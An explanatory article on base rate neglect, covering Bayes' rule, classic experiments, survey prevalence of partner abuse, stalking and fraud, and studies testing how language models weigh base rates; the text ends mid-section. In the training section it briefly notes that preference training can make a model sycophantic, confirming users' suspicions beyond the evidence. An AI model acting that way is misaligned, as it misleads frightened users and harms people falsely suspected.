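# Base rate neglect when language models judge rare personal dangers

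## Base rates and what it means to neglect them

A base rate, also called prevalence, is how common a condition or event is in a stated group. Base rate neglect means giving that figure less weight than probability theory requires when judging an individual case. Psychologists have run controlled experiments on it since the early 1970s, at first with students and physicians. The same question now arises for language models because people ask chatbots about serious but uncommon dangers. They ask whether a message is a scam, whether an acquaintance is stalking them, or whether a partner is abusive.

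Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her partner checks her phone, sulks when she sees friends and has asked her to share her location. She wants to know whether this is abuse. If he had hit her, nobody would need statistics to answer. But partners who are merely insecure also do the things she describes, so a sound answer needs two inputs. One is how strongly the details point to abuse, which depends on how much more often they occur in abusive relationships than in others. The other is the base rate, or how common abuse is among relationships like hers to begin with. Her message provides the details but almost certainly not the base rate, so the model has to supply one.

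### Bayes' rule and a worked case

Bayes' rule is the theorem for combining the two inputs. It starts from a prior probability, which a judge holds before taking a piece of evidence into account, and yields a posterior probability, which the judge should hold afterwards. For someone who knows nothing else about the case, the base rate is the natural prior. The evidence enters through two rates. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real cases that a test or a judge flags; the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the same test or judge flags wrongly. Write D for "the danger is real" and S for "the sign is present", and the rule is:

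P(D | S) = P(S | D) × P(D) / [P(S | D) × P(D) + P(S | not D) × P(not D)]

Here P(D) is the prior, P(S | D) the sensitivity and P(S | not D) the false positive rate. The numerator is the probability that a case is real and shows the sign. The denominator adds the probability that a case is harmless and shows the sign.

The same rule in odds form is easier to do in one's head:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

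The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the sign appears when the danger is real than when it is not, so it equals the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate.

Take an invented danger with a prevalence of 1%, and a sign that appears in 80% of real cases and 10% of harmless ones. (The 1% is not an estimate for abuse or for any other actual danger.) The likelihood ratio is 8. The prior odds are 1 to 99, the posterior odds are 8 to 99, and the posterior probability is 8/107, or about 7.5%. The probability form gives the same result: 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099). The arithmetic is easier to see in natural frequencies, which express probabilities as counts of cases. For 1,000 people:

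| | Sign present | Sign absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger real | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Most people who show the sign are in no danger, even though the sign is a fairly good one. The group in no danger is so much larger that a tenth of it (99 of 990 people) is far more than four-fifths of the group in danger (8 of 10).

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 8 in 107, or about 7.5%. It is easy to confuse with sensitivity, which is the share of people in danger who show the sign, here 80%. The positive predictive value also changes with prevalence, even if the sign's sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same. If the danger affected 20% of the group, the positive predictive value would be 67%. If it affected one person in 1,000, the value would be under 1%.

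Strong evidence can overcome a low base rate. Raising a 1% prior to even odds takes a likelihood ratio of 99, so a sign present in 80% of real cases would have to appear in fewer than one in 120 harmless cases. Some specific and unusual details may well be strong enough evidence. A 7.5% probability is still worth taking seriously, since it is more than seven times the prior. It could justify an easy precaution, depending on how harmful a false alarm or a missed danger would be and on whether the 1% came from the right group.

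### The classic experiments

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that psychologists had written short personality sketches of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then read the same five sketches and judged each man's likely profession on a scale from 0 to 100. One of the men, Jack, was careful and conservative, took no interest in politics, and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

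The experimenters did not need to know how informative any sketch was. The likelihood ratio for Jack is the same in both groups, so it cancels when one divides the posterior odds of the group that heard of 70 engineers by those of the group that heard of 30. This leaves the ratio of the prior odds, (70/30) / (30/70), or 5.44. If people who heard of 30 engineers put Jack at 50%, people who heard of 70 should have put him at about 84%. The mean judgements across the sketches were 50% in the group that heard of 30 and 55% in the group that heard of 70.

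Participants used the base rate correctly when they had no other information. Asked about a man with no description, the two groups answered 30% and 70%, which is correct. Kahneman and Tversky also described a man named Dick (married, able, well liked by colleagues) in a sketch written to give no information about his profession. The median answer for Dick was 50% in both groups, so the same people who had used the base rate without a description ignored it when given an uninformative one.

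The proposed explanation was representativeness, the habit of judging probability by how closely a case resembles a typical example. In a companion study, 114 psychology graduate students ranked fields of study by how likely a tidy, unsociable student called Tom W. was to be in each. Their ranking correlated at 0.97 with other people's ranking of how similar Tom W. was to the typical student in each field, and at −0.65 with estimates of how many students each field had. Judgments of danger could plausibly rest on resemblance in the same way when a partner is like the abuser in a film or a leaflet.

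Resemblance cannot fully explain base rate neglect, because Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, also found it in a problem that doesn't involve resemblance. A taxi is involved in a hit-and-run at night in a city where 85% of taxis are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says the taxi was Green, and a court test shows that the witness names either colour correctly 80% of the time. The prior odds of Green are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the posterior odds are 12 to 17 and the probability that the taxi was Green is 41%. The median answer was 80%, which is just the witness's accuracy, and only about one person in ten came near 41%. Changing the order of the information, the majority colour or the size of the base rate made little difference to the pattern.

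Bar-Hillel argued that people ignore base rates because they think them irrelevant, and cited an experiment by Lyon and Slovic as support. Half of their participants chose the argument that only the witness mattered, although the options included the correct argument, that both the witness and the base rate mattered. On this account, people use a base rate when they can see it as causally connected to the case. "Most taxis here are Blue" seems irrelevant to this taxi, much as "most jealous partners are not abusive" may seem irrelevant to this partner.

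Some of the real-world examples in the same work are close to personal danger. Several legal writers had pointed out that because violence is rare, a person detained on a prediction of dangerousness is more likely than not to be harmless. Bar-Hillel also drew on Meehl and Rosen's 1955 warning that clinicians should trust a psychological test less when it returns a rare verdict such as "suicidal" than when it returns a common one, which clinicians apparently did not realise.

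The best-known medical example comes from Eddy (1982), *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, which examines how physicians interpret mammograms when deciding whether to biopsy a breast mass. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer recounts it in the Association for Psychological Science's *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care*. Eddy gave physicians a base rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 9.6%, close to those in the invented case above. About 95 out of 100 physicians put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at around 75%, when the correct answer is a little under 8%.

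Gigerenzer calls that study informal, and the near-unanimity may not be typical. When he and Ulrich Hoffrage tested German doctors more systematically, the estimates ranged from 1% to 90%. Doctors still found such problems difficult. In *The Impact of Information Representation on Bayesian Reasoning*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 Munich physicians four diagnostic problems of this type. Only 10% of the answers were correct when the figures were given as percentages, but the physicians did considerably better with counts of patients.

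### How far people really neglect base rates

*The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (Koehler, 1996) reviewed this literature and concluded that psychologists had overstated the fallacy. It argued that people almost always make some use of base rates, and use them more when they have learned them implicitly or when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the details of the case. In the lawyer–engineer data, the gap between 50% and 55% was small but statistically significant, which supports the claim that people do not ignore base rates entirely. But the participants' judgments shifted far less than Bayes' rule requires, so they still neglected the base rate in the sense of underweighting it.

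Koehler's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that base rates outside the laboratory are ambiguous, unreliable and unstable, whereas the taxi problem supplies a known base rate and a known error rate. Before marking answers against Bayes' rule, a researcher should therefore check that its assumptions hold and that the person was trying to estimate a probability. The woman asking about her partner may instead want to know whether to leave him. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996) replies that Koehler may have overstated the case, and that laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard remain useful. Both positions have some merit for personal dangers. There is no agreed likelihood ratio for "he checks my phone", so we can't calculate an exact correct answer to her question. But the same account should produce a lower probability in a group where the danger is rarer,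 and the lawyer–engineer design tests whether it does.

Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, noted that almost all the evidence for neglect came from problems with very low base rates, high hit rates and low false alarm rates. They tested a wider range of problems and modelled each participant separately. Neglect appeared across the wider range too, but the participants split into a group who almost entirely ignored the base rate and a group who almost entirely accounted for it, so an average showing "moderate neglect" would have described few of them. A model that adds the pieces of information, where Bayes' rule would multiply them, fitted the first group better, and a Bayesian model best described the second.

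The split may depend as much on the problem as on the person. In *How People Use Statistics*, Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025) worded the same calculation in two ways, with a base rate of 25%, an accuracy of 80% and a correct answer of 57%. When the story was about coloured balls and urns, many people answered 25%, the base rate alone. When it was about taxis and a witness, many more answered 80%, the accuracy alone. Much of the shift came from individuals who switched from one figure to the other between wordings. Strengthening the evidence also reduced use of the base rate. In an urn problem with a base rate of 15%, raising the share of matching balls from 70% to 90% cut the proportion of people who answered with the base rate alone from 33% to 23%, and raised the proportion who answered with the evidence alone from about 16% to 23%. Hardly anyone moved to the correct answer. Bordalo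 and colleagues attribute this to attention, arguing that people focus on the most salient feature of a problem and use only the number attached to it. A frightened user's account of a partner resembles the witness's report much more than the urn problem.

Whether people are given the base rate also affects how much they neglect it. In *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) had 107 people draw a histogram of their beliefs about the share of red chips in a bag, look at five chips, and draw the histogram again. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave their own prior, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (used in full). Most people disregarded their priors completely or almost completely. In two further experiments, the researchers told participants the prior, and participants neglected it less. Chatbot users rarely state a prior,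 so their questions resemble the first experiment, in which participants were not given one.

Howe and colleagues also caution that you cannot tell which part of the reasoning went wrong from a single number, and this applies to any test of a chatbot. If a model puts the chance of abuse at 60% when 20% would be right, it may have underweighted the base rate, overrated the evidence, or started from a higher base rate than the tester had in mind.

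### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next. Then, in preference training, people or another model compare answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind that the raters prefer. In reinforcement training, the model attempts a task many times, a rule scores each attempt, and the training makes the better attempts more probable. In mathematics, the score can be whether the answer is right. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, largely through reinforcement training, to write out its working before its final answer.

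None of these stages ordinarily trains a model on how often a danger turns out to be real among the people who describe it. Text prediction rewards matching what people write, and people probably write far more about partners who proved dangerous than about partners who only sulked. Preference training can add sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user more than the evidence warrants, if raters like to see suspicions confirmed. However, the training text almost certainly contains many copies of Bayes' rule and of the taxi and mammography problems with their solutions, and a reasoning model has room to do the calculation. A correct answer to the mammography problem is therefore weak evidence about how the same model will handle the woman's question, where nobody has labelled a base rate or asked for a calculation.

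## How prevalence should enter a judgement about abuse, fraud or stalking

The woman whose partner checks her phone gave the chatbot no base rate, so it needs one from elsewhere to answer well. Official surveys are the obvious source. In them, the lifetime rates of partner violence, stalking and fraud are well above the 1% invented for the worked case. But the surveys measure how many people a danger has affected, and she wants to know whether it explains her partner's behaviour. A model needs several steps to get from the survey rate to an answer, and it can go wrong at each.

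### What the official surveys measure

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the country's main survey of partner violence. *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (Zhang Kudon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 15,609 adults who took part in 2023 and 2024. It covers sexual violence, physical violence and stalking by a partner, a term that includes dates and casual encounters as well as spouses. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) measures domestic abuse by partners and other family members in England and Wales. Its *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (2026) also gives a figure for abuse at any time since the age of 16.

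The World Health Organization's *Violence against women* (2026) gives a worldwide lifetime rate for physical and sexual violence by a husband or male partner. Experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Almost one in three women has experienced violence from a partner* (2025) give the past-year rate from the same set of estimates. The Federal Reserve's *Banking* (2026) covers US adults' self-reported experiences of fraud in 2025.

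| Danger and group | Lifetime | Past year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence or stalking by a partner, US women | 34.0% | 5.2% | Zhang Kudon and colleagues |
| Violence or stalking by a partner, US men | 17.0% | 2.3% | Zhang Kudon and colleagues |
| Physical or sexual violence by a partner, women worldwide who have had one | 24.7% | 11.4% | WHO; Science Media Centre Spain |
| Domestic abuse, people aged 16 and over, England and Wales | 24.6% | 9.6% | ONS; ONS |
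| Financial fraud, US adults | – | 20% | Federal Reserve |

About one US woman in three has experienced partner violence in her lifetime, and about one in 19 experiences it in a single year. Counting only physical violence, the rates are 22.5% over a lifetime and 1.4% in the past year.

Stalking has a similar gap between lifetime and past-year rates. VAWnet's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (2025), a summary from an online library on domestic violence, gives the CDC's lifetime rates for stalking by anyone as 22.5% of women and 9.7% of men. The Jersey Evening Post's *Experiences of stalking* cites ONS figures for England and Wales, where 20.2% of women and 8.7% of men have been stalked since the age of 16, and 3.9% of people aged 16 and over were stalked in the past year.

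Estimates of past-year stalking in the United States vary widely between surveys. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Stalking Victimization, 2019* puts the rate at 1.3% of people aged 16 and over. An earlier round of the CDC survey, which VAWnet's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* also summarises, put it at 6.9% of women and 4.1% of men in 2016–17, a simple average of about 5.5%. With the sign from the worked case, which has a likelihood ratio of 8, a prior of 1.3% gives a posterior of about 10%, and a prior of 5.5% gives about 32%.

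A careful judge would start from a range of priors, because all of these estimates have known weaknesses and rates vary by place. Only 16.5% of the people the CDC approached responded, and its sample leaves out people who are homeless or living in institutions. ONS reports that partner abuse rose from 6.1% to 7.9% in a year, but changes to the questionnaire probably account for some of the increase. WHO thinks that true rates are likely to be much higher than reported ones because of stigma. The lifetime rate for US women ranges from 21.0% to 48.1% between states, and the past-year rate worldwide ranges from 5% in Europe and North America to 38% in Oceania (excluding Australia and New Zealand).

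Far fewer people report fraud than experience it, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of prevalence. In 2025, consumers filed 3 million fraud reports with a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) database, equal to a little over 1% of the adult population. But *The Rising Scam Economy* (FTC, 2026) cites research showing that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. When the FTC surveyed the public, 15.9% of respondents had been fraud victims in 2017, according to Security Magazine's *40 Million U.S. Adults Were Victims of Fraud in 2017*. The Federal Reserve's figure is higher, at 20%, but most of that is credit card fraud, for which customers seldom have to pay. Other kinds of fraud, which are probably closer to what people ask chatbots about, affected 8% of adults.

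### From a year of someone's life to a single event

Even the correct past-year rate of a danger is not the probability that the danger explains a particular event. Suppose a woman unexpectedly meets a colleague outside her gym and asks whether he is stalking her. At the ONS rate, 39 of every 1,000 people have a stalker this year. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that everyone meets an acquaintance by chance 20 times a year and that each stalker engineers another ten meetings. Those 1,000 people would have 20,000 chance meetings and 390 engineered ones, so stalking would explain about 2% of unexpected meetings, although about one woman in five is stalked during her life. A second or third meeting with the same man would raise the probability.

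The lifetime rate for partner violence needs a similar correction, since it covers every partner a woman has ever had. If each woman had five partners, and each partner had the same independent chance of being violent, a lifetime rate of 34% would correspond to about 8% per partner. The true per-partner rate would be higher if the same women tend to have more than one violent partner. Either way, a model is wrong to quote "one in three women" as the chance that a particular man is violent.

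For scam messages, the correction probably goes in the opposite direction. Most scam messages find no victim, so far more people are targeted than defrauded. The National Institute of Justice's *Examining Financial Fraud Against Older Adults* gives past-year victimisation rates of 2.7% to 6.6% for older adults, depending on the study. It also cites a survey in which 34.8% of people aged 50 or over had been either a target or a victim of fraud in the past five years. The periods differ, but the gap is probably mainly due to the survey's inclusion of attempts. When someone asks about an unexpected text demanding a parcel fee, the relevant base rate is the share of such texts that are scams. None of these surveys measures that share, but it could easily be more than half.

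### Choosing the reference class

The reference class is the group of similar cases that supplies the base rate, and every person belongs to many such groups. The woman with the jealous partner could be grouped with all adults, with women, perhaps with 22-year-olds, or with people whose partners check their phones. ONS found that past-year domestic abuse was significantly more common among people aged 16 to 24 than among older people, and among people who had ever been homeless. Narrower groups resemble her more closely but have less data, and the narrowest have none. Statisticians call the difficulty of choosing a group the reference class problem, and it has no general solution.

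Whether a characteristic matters can also depend on how the danger is defined. In the Federal Reserve's data, 13% of adults under 30 and 26% of those aged 60 and over experienced fraud. Excluding credit card fraud, the rates were 7% and 9%. If a user is 70, a model would be right to raise its estimate sharply for fraud in general, but only slightly for fraud that doesn't involve a credit card.

People who ask a chatbot about a danger are not a random sample of the population. Suppose that 5% of women are in danger from a partner, and that half of them ask a chatbot about the risk, compared with a tenth of other women. Of 1,000 women, 25 of the 50 in danger would ask, and so would 95 of the other 950. So 25 of the 120 women who ask, or 21%, would be in danger, about four times the rate among women in general.

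In the worked case, the sign raised a prior of 1% to a posterior of 7.5%. With a prior of about 20%, the same sign gives a posterior of 67%. If 200 of 1,000 askers are in danger, the sign appears in 160 of those 200 cases (80%) and in 80 of the 800 harmless ones (10%), so 160 of the 240 people who show it are in danger. A tester who assumes the 1% prior would mark an answer of 67% as gross base rate neglect, even though the model might have reasoned correctly from a sensible estimate of how many askers are in danger.

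People usually ask because something has worried them, so worrying signs will be more common among askers in harmless relationships than among harmless couples in general. If the sign appeared in 40% of harmless cases among askers, 320 of the 800 would show it and the posterior would fall from 67% to 33%. Choosing "women whose partners check their phones" as the reference class and then treating the phone-checking as further evidence would also count the same fact twice.

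Official surveys don't provide the right adjustment, because none of them samples chatbot users. People in danger probably ask more often because they are afraid. But anxious people in safe relationships may ask repeatedly, and some of the people in most danger may never ask, because a partner reads their messages or because they blame themselves. The 20% is therefore a plausible prior for illustration, not an estimate.

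### What the details of the account are worth

A judge must decide what the details are evidence of before weighing them. The CDC classes some controlling behaviour as psychological aggression, which it reports separately from the violence in the table above. Zhang Kudon and colleagues found that 18.6% of women had ever had a partner who monitored them by insisting on hearing about their whereabouts and activities, and 16.0% had had one who tried to cut them off from family or friends. If the woman is asking whether her partner's behaviour counts as controlling, her account may be nearly enough to answer her without a base rate. If she is asking whether he is likely to become violent, the base rate matters a great deal. WHO lists men's controlling behaviour as a risk factor for partner violence, so it is relevant evidence, but the listing doesn't provide a likelihood ratio.

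Studies of victims supply only half of the likelihood ratio. According to CDC's *Stalking*, 78% of female stalking victims reported that someone had followed, watched or spied on them, which is in effect the sign's sensitivity. Judging how strongly the sign points to stalking also requires knowing what share of women without a stalker believe that someone is watching them. Leaflets that list warning signs tend to have the same gap, because the signs come from real cases.

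Accounts of a frightening partner usually contain several red flags. Their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the signs are conditionally independent, which means that among harmless partners one sign makes the others no more likely, and the same holds among dangerous ones. In practice, an insecure but harmless man may well check his partner's phone, sulk when she goes out and ask for her location, all because he is insecure. Treating three such signs as independent, with a ratio of 8 each, would give a combined ratio of 512 and raise a prior of 1% to 84%, which could overstate the danger.

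The next table shows how much this matters for 10,000 people with a prevalence of 1%. In the middle column, the signs are independent, so each further sign appears in a tenth of the remaining harmless cases. In the right-hand column, each further sign appears in half of them, because one insecure temperament produces all three signs.

| Signs present | In danger | Harmless, signs independent | Harmless, signs related |
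|---|---|---|---|
| None required | 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| First | 80 | 990 | 990 |
| First and second | 64 | 99 | 495 |
| All three | 51 | 10 | 248 |
| Probability of danger given all three | | 84% | 17% |

Signs are probably related among dangerous partners too, which raises the probability again. But even if every dangerous partner who showed the first sign also showed the other two, it would rise only from 17% to 24%. Two signs can, however, be stronger evidence than multiplication suggests if their harmless explanations rarely occur together. A model's judgement should therefore depend on how often a harmless relationship would produce that particular combination of red flags, rather than on how many there are.

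The model also has only her account. Its evidence is her report that he checks her phone, so the likelihood ratio must compare how often abusive and harmless cases produce such a report. She may have left out that they check each other's phones by agreement, or described the worst week of a good year. If selective telling doubled the share of harmless cases that produce such a report, from 10% to 20%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 8 to 4. With a 20% prior, the posterior would fall from 67% to 50%.

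People in abusive relationships may play down what is happening or leave out the violence because they are ashamed, so an account that doesn't mention violence is only weak evidence that there was none. A model that discounted every complaint because it came from one side could miss real abuse. When it is unclear whether a relationship is abusive, it is often best to ask a question that would help settle it, such as what happens when the person refuses to hand over their phone to their partner.

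### When a small probability justifies action

A probability does not by itself determine what someone should do. That also depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C_fp the cost of taking a step when there is no danger, and C_fn the cost of failing to take it when there is. On average, taking the step costs (1 − p) × C_fp and not taking it costs p × C_fn. Taking it is the better choice when p × C_fn is greater than (1 − p) × C_fp, which rearranges to:

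p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A 7.5% probability is well above that. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, doing nothing would cause 3.75 units on average and taking the step about 0.93. So it can be right to suggest that the woman talk to a friend or a helpline even though she is probably not in danger. For the same reason, it can be right to tell someone to ring the bank on the number printed on their card before answering a text.

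If falsely accusing the partner did as much harm as missing a real danger, the threshold for an accusation would be 50%. At an estimated probability of 7.5%, an accusation would be wrong about 12 times for every time it was right. An estimate of 67% would exceed the threshold. Each step has its own threshold, so the same estimate can justify one piece of advice but not another.

C_fn must include only the harm that the step would prevent, and a helpline call does not prevent all the harm of an abusive relationship. If it prevented only a tenth, the ratio of costs would drop from 50 to 5 and the threshold would rise to 17%, above the 7.5% probability of abuse. The formula also assumes that the step helps when the danger is real. Confronting a violent partner could provoke him, so advising it may be wrong even when abuse is nearly certain.

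Failing to recognize a real case can lead to extreme harm. WHO reports that in 2023 partners and other family members killed an average of 140 women and girls a day worldwide, and it links partner violence to injury, depression and post-traumatic stress. In the CDC's data, nearly 69% of female stalking victims and 80% of male victims had been threatened with physical harm. Fraud does less damage on average but can still be ruinous. The Federal Reserve found that, among people who lost money to fraud that did not involve a credit card, half lost at least $500, and a tenth of those aged 60 and over lost $15,000 or more before any recovery.

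False alarms also do serious harm, some of it to people who never spoke to the chatbot. A woman may leave a good relationship, or stay in it and be afraid of a man who is only insecure. The man may lose his partner and, if they have children, much of his time with the children. An acquaintance may face a police complaint over a coincidence, and a customer who has learned to distrust every message may ignore a genuine fraud alert from the bank. When a danger is rare, these harms fall on many people. In the worked case, 99 people receive a false alarm for every 8 whom the sign correctly identifies. Victim surveys don't count people who were falsely suspected, so the harm is harder to measure, and a developer who looked only at the official statistics would set the threshold too low.

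### Asking for the probability separately from the advice

A model can recommend caution without neglecting the base rate. Suppose the right probability of abuse is 7.5%, and two models both suggest a helpline. If one estimates the probability at 7.5% and the other at 75%, only the second has misjudged it. If a third model estimated 7.5% but told the woman to leave her partner at once, its mistake would probably lie in how it weighed the consequences, and more attention to base rates would not correct it.

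A test of base rate neglect must therefore ask for a probability separately from the advice, preferably in a separate conversation, so that the model does not adjust its estimate to fit a recommendation it has already made. The question should name the event, the period and the reference class, as in "Of 100 women in this survey who gave this account, how many experienced physical violence from their partner within the past year?" The answer is much easier to mark than an answer to "Is this abuse?", which specifies none of the three. The tester can then change the base rate and keep the account the same, as Kahneman and Tversky did in their study of engineers and lawyers.

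Many evaluations of chatbots score only the response. In *Same violence, different answer*, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) gave seven language models a message from a woman whose boyfriend wants to see her phone's location. She asks for help writing a letter that apologises for refusing and accepts all the blame. They varied his stated motive and distress, and collected 3,528 replies across nine languages. They scored whether the model wrote the letter, and whether it named the behaviour as control, challenged her self-blame and affirmed her right to privacy. This is a reasonable test of protective behaviour, but no model had to give a probability. Because every prompt described the same predicament, a model that called all location sharing coercive would also have received full marks for naming control.

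The results also show that a model can recognise controlling behaviour without refusing to help with it. Two of the models refused to write the letter in every language. The other five refused in 70% of replies in English but only 20% in Chinese, though they named the behaviour as control in about 60% of replies in both languages. A tester who looked only at the refusals might have wrongly concluded that the models were much worse at recognising control in Chinese.

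## Tests that give the model the base rate

The easiest tests to mark state the prevalence in the prompt. The model doesn't have to know how common anything is or choose a reference class, so a wrong answer can't come from a different but reasonable prior. These tests measure only whether the model gives the stated number its proper weight. Researchers have run them since the first popular chatbots appeared, but mostly with professions, coloured balls and mammograms, so the results are only indirect evidence about cases like the woman with the jealous partner. A model that ignores a stated base rate is unlikely to do better when it must supply one itself, and even a model that passes these tests may fail then.

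### The first chatbots

Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave the mammography problem to ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in March 2023, and again in August, when they also tested GPT-4. ChatGPT-3.5 used Bayes' rule in March and answered correctly, but in August it didn't use the rule and got the answer wrong. Bard gave the incidence of the disease as its answer in March, but answered correctly in August, as did GPT-4. A chatbot's answers vary from run to run, so the changes between March and August may be due to chance.

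Talboy and Fuller also tested a version without the numbers that still asked for a numerical answer. Both GPT models gave 10%, which Talboy and Fuller identify as the incidence, and Bard gave 80%, the sensitivity. The intended answer was 7.7%, which can't be right if the incidence is 10%, because a positive result on a useful test must raise the probability above the incidence. With an incidence of 10% and the error rates from Eddy's version of the problem, the answer would be about 48%. An incidence of 1% gives roughly the intended answer, so the 10% is probably a mistake. The more useful finding is that the models tended to calculate when the prompt contained numbers, though not reliably.

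In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) tested three generations of ChatGPT on a problem with almost no story. Two bingo cages hold known mixtures of two kinds of ball. A random device selects one cage with stated odds, which are the base rate and change between trials. The experimenter then draws a sample of balls from the selected cage. The subject sees the sample and either says which cage it probably came from or gives a probability.

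The researchers scored decision efficiency, which is the expected payoff from a subject's choices as a share of the expected payoff from following Bayes' rule. GPT-3.5 reached 75%, GPT-4 93% and GPT-4o 99%, while people in the original experiments averaged 96%. In their written working, GPT-3.5 ignored the prior, GPT-4 generally recognised that Bayes' rule applied but made algebraic mistakes, and GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes. In a limited check, the early reasoning model o1 came close to 100%.

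People can score well on decision efficiency without accurate beliefs, as the human score shows. Only a minority of the people held Bayesian beliefs, but choosing the more likely cage requires only an estimate on the correct side of 50%. Somebody who thinks the probability is 90% when it is 60% still picks the right cage. Decisions about danger often depend on much lower probabilities. If calling a helpline is worthwhile when the chance of abuse is above 2%, the difference between 1% and 10% matters, but both estimates lead to the same answer on a test that only requires picking the more likely of two possibilities. Mu and colleagues note that only Bayesian beliefs lead to the best choice under every possible set of payoffs.

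### Changing the base rate and keeping the description

Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, ran three experiments, giving the models less information each time. The first used 16 problems that contained everything needed for the calculation, many of them adapted from the classic studies. The five strongest models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, averaged at least 93% on 13 of the problems but only 39% on the hardest. The available human results were all below 60%. Six smaller or older models averaged under 30% on nine of the problems, often because they made arithmetic errors or misunderstood the question.

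The second experiment stated the base rate but not how informative the evidence was, as in Kahneman and Tversky's study of engineers and lawyers. According to the prompt, psychologists had interviewed 100 successful professors and written a description of each. In one version, 75 worked in computer science and 25 in the humanities. The other version reversed the numbers. The model read a description of "Jason", supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and gave the probability that he was a computer scientist. Li and Rui wrote one description to fit the stereotype of a computer scientist, one to fit that of a humanities scholar, and one that was characteristic of neither.

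Let L be the likelihood ratio of a description in favour of computer science. The prior odds are 75 to 25, or 3, in the first version and 25 to 75, or 1/3, in the second. Bayes' rule then gives:

posterior odds with 75 computer scientists = 3 × L

posterior odds with 25 computer scientists = 1/3 × L

ratio of the two = (3 × L) / (1/3 × L) = 9

L cancels, as it did in the study of engineers and lawyers, so the factor is 9 for any description. Estimates of 97% and 78% would be consistent, and so would 75% and 25%, because the odds in each pair differ by a factor of 9.

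The table shows each model's average estimate, in per cent, first for the high base rate and then for the low one. The ratio of the odds is in brackets.

| | Uncharacteristic description | Computer science stereotype | Humanities stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75, 25 (9.00) | 78, 74 (1.25) | 24, 24 (1.04) |
| GPT-4 | 75, 25 (9.00) | 82, 79 (1.18) | 21, 20 (1.02) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 75, 25 (8.86) | 76, 65 (1.68) | 21, 17 (1.29) |
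| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71, 27 (6.36) | 89, 76 (2.58) | 24, 20 (1.28) |
| Mistral Large | 75, 50 (3.00) | 84, 77 (1.62) | 30, 30 (1.00) |
| Llama 3 70B | 75, 25 (9.00) | 88, 83 (1.52) | 20, 13 (1.60) |
| People | 63, 43 (2.25) | 81, 67 (2.02) | 32, 19 (1.99) |

When the description was uncharacteristic, four of the six models had ratios within rounding error of 9, which a model can achieve just by repeating the base rate. With a stereotyped description, every model's ratio was much closer to 1 than to 9. GPT-4o gave a 74% probability that Jason was a computer scientist when a quarter of the professors were, so it should have given 96% when three-quarters were, but it gave 78%. Its two estimates imply that the description multiplied the odds by 8.5 in the first version and by 1.2 in the second, although the description was identical in both.

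The human figures come from Kahneman and Tversky's experiment and later replications, which used a 70 to 30 split, so the correct ratio for people is 5.44. To compare people with the models, one can treat the observed ratio as the correct ratio raised to a power w, where 1 means full use of the base rate and 0 means none. For the computer science stereotype, w is about 0.4 for people and ranges from 0.08 to 0.43 for the models. For the humanities stereotype, it is again about 0.4 for people but no higher than 0.21 for any model. So the models mostly neglected the base rate more than people did when the description was vivid. When the description was uncharacteristic, most models used the base rate far better than people did, with w at about 1 for four models and 0.48 for people.

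This is the pattern that representativeness would produce, and it is worrying for accounts of danger, which tend to be vivid. The models' ability to calculate was probably not the obstacle, since most of them had solved fully specified problems, and GPT-4o came close to 9 on the stereotyped descriptions when Li and Rui changed a single word of the request. It seems that the models often didn't start a calculation unless the prompt looked like a probability exercise. (The third experiment withheld the base rate as well.)

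Li and Rui suggest that training produced both habits. Worked mathematics problems would teach a model to apply Bayes' rule when it recognises the format. Preference training compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, which could teach the model to look for distinguishing features and disregard how common each category is. The first half of this conjecture fits their results, but the second is more speculative because every model they tested had already been through preference training. Comparing the same models before and after preference training would test it better.

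### What reasoning adds

None of the six models in the Jason test was a reasoning model. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared newer models with their reasoning switched on and off. It used ProteinWorld, a set of classification problems the researchers built around fictional proteins. Each prompt lists eight proteins, the prior probability of each, and how each protein's measurable attributes are distributed. It then gives the results of up to six experiments on an unknown protein, and the model must return the probability that the unknown protein is each of the eight.

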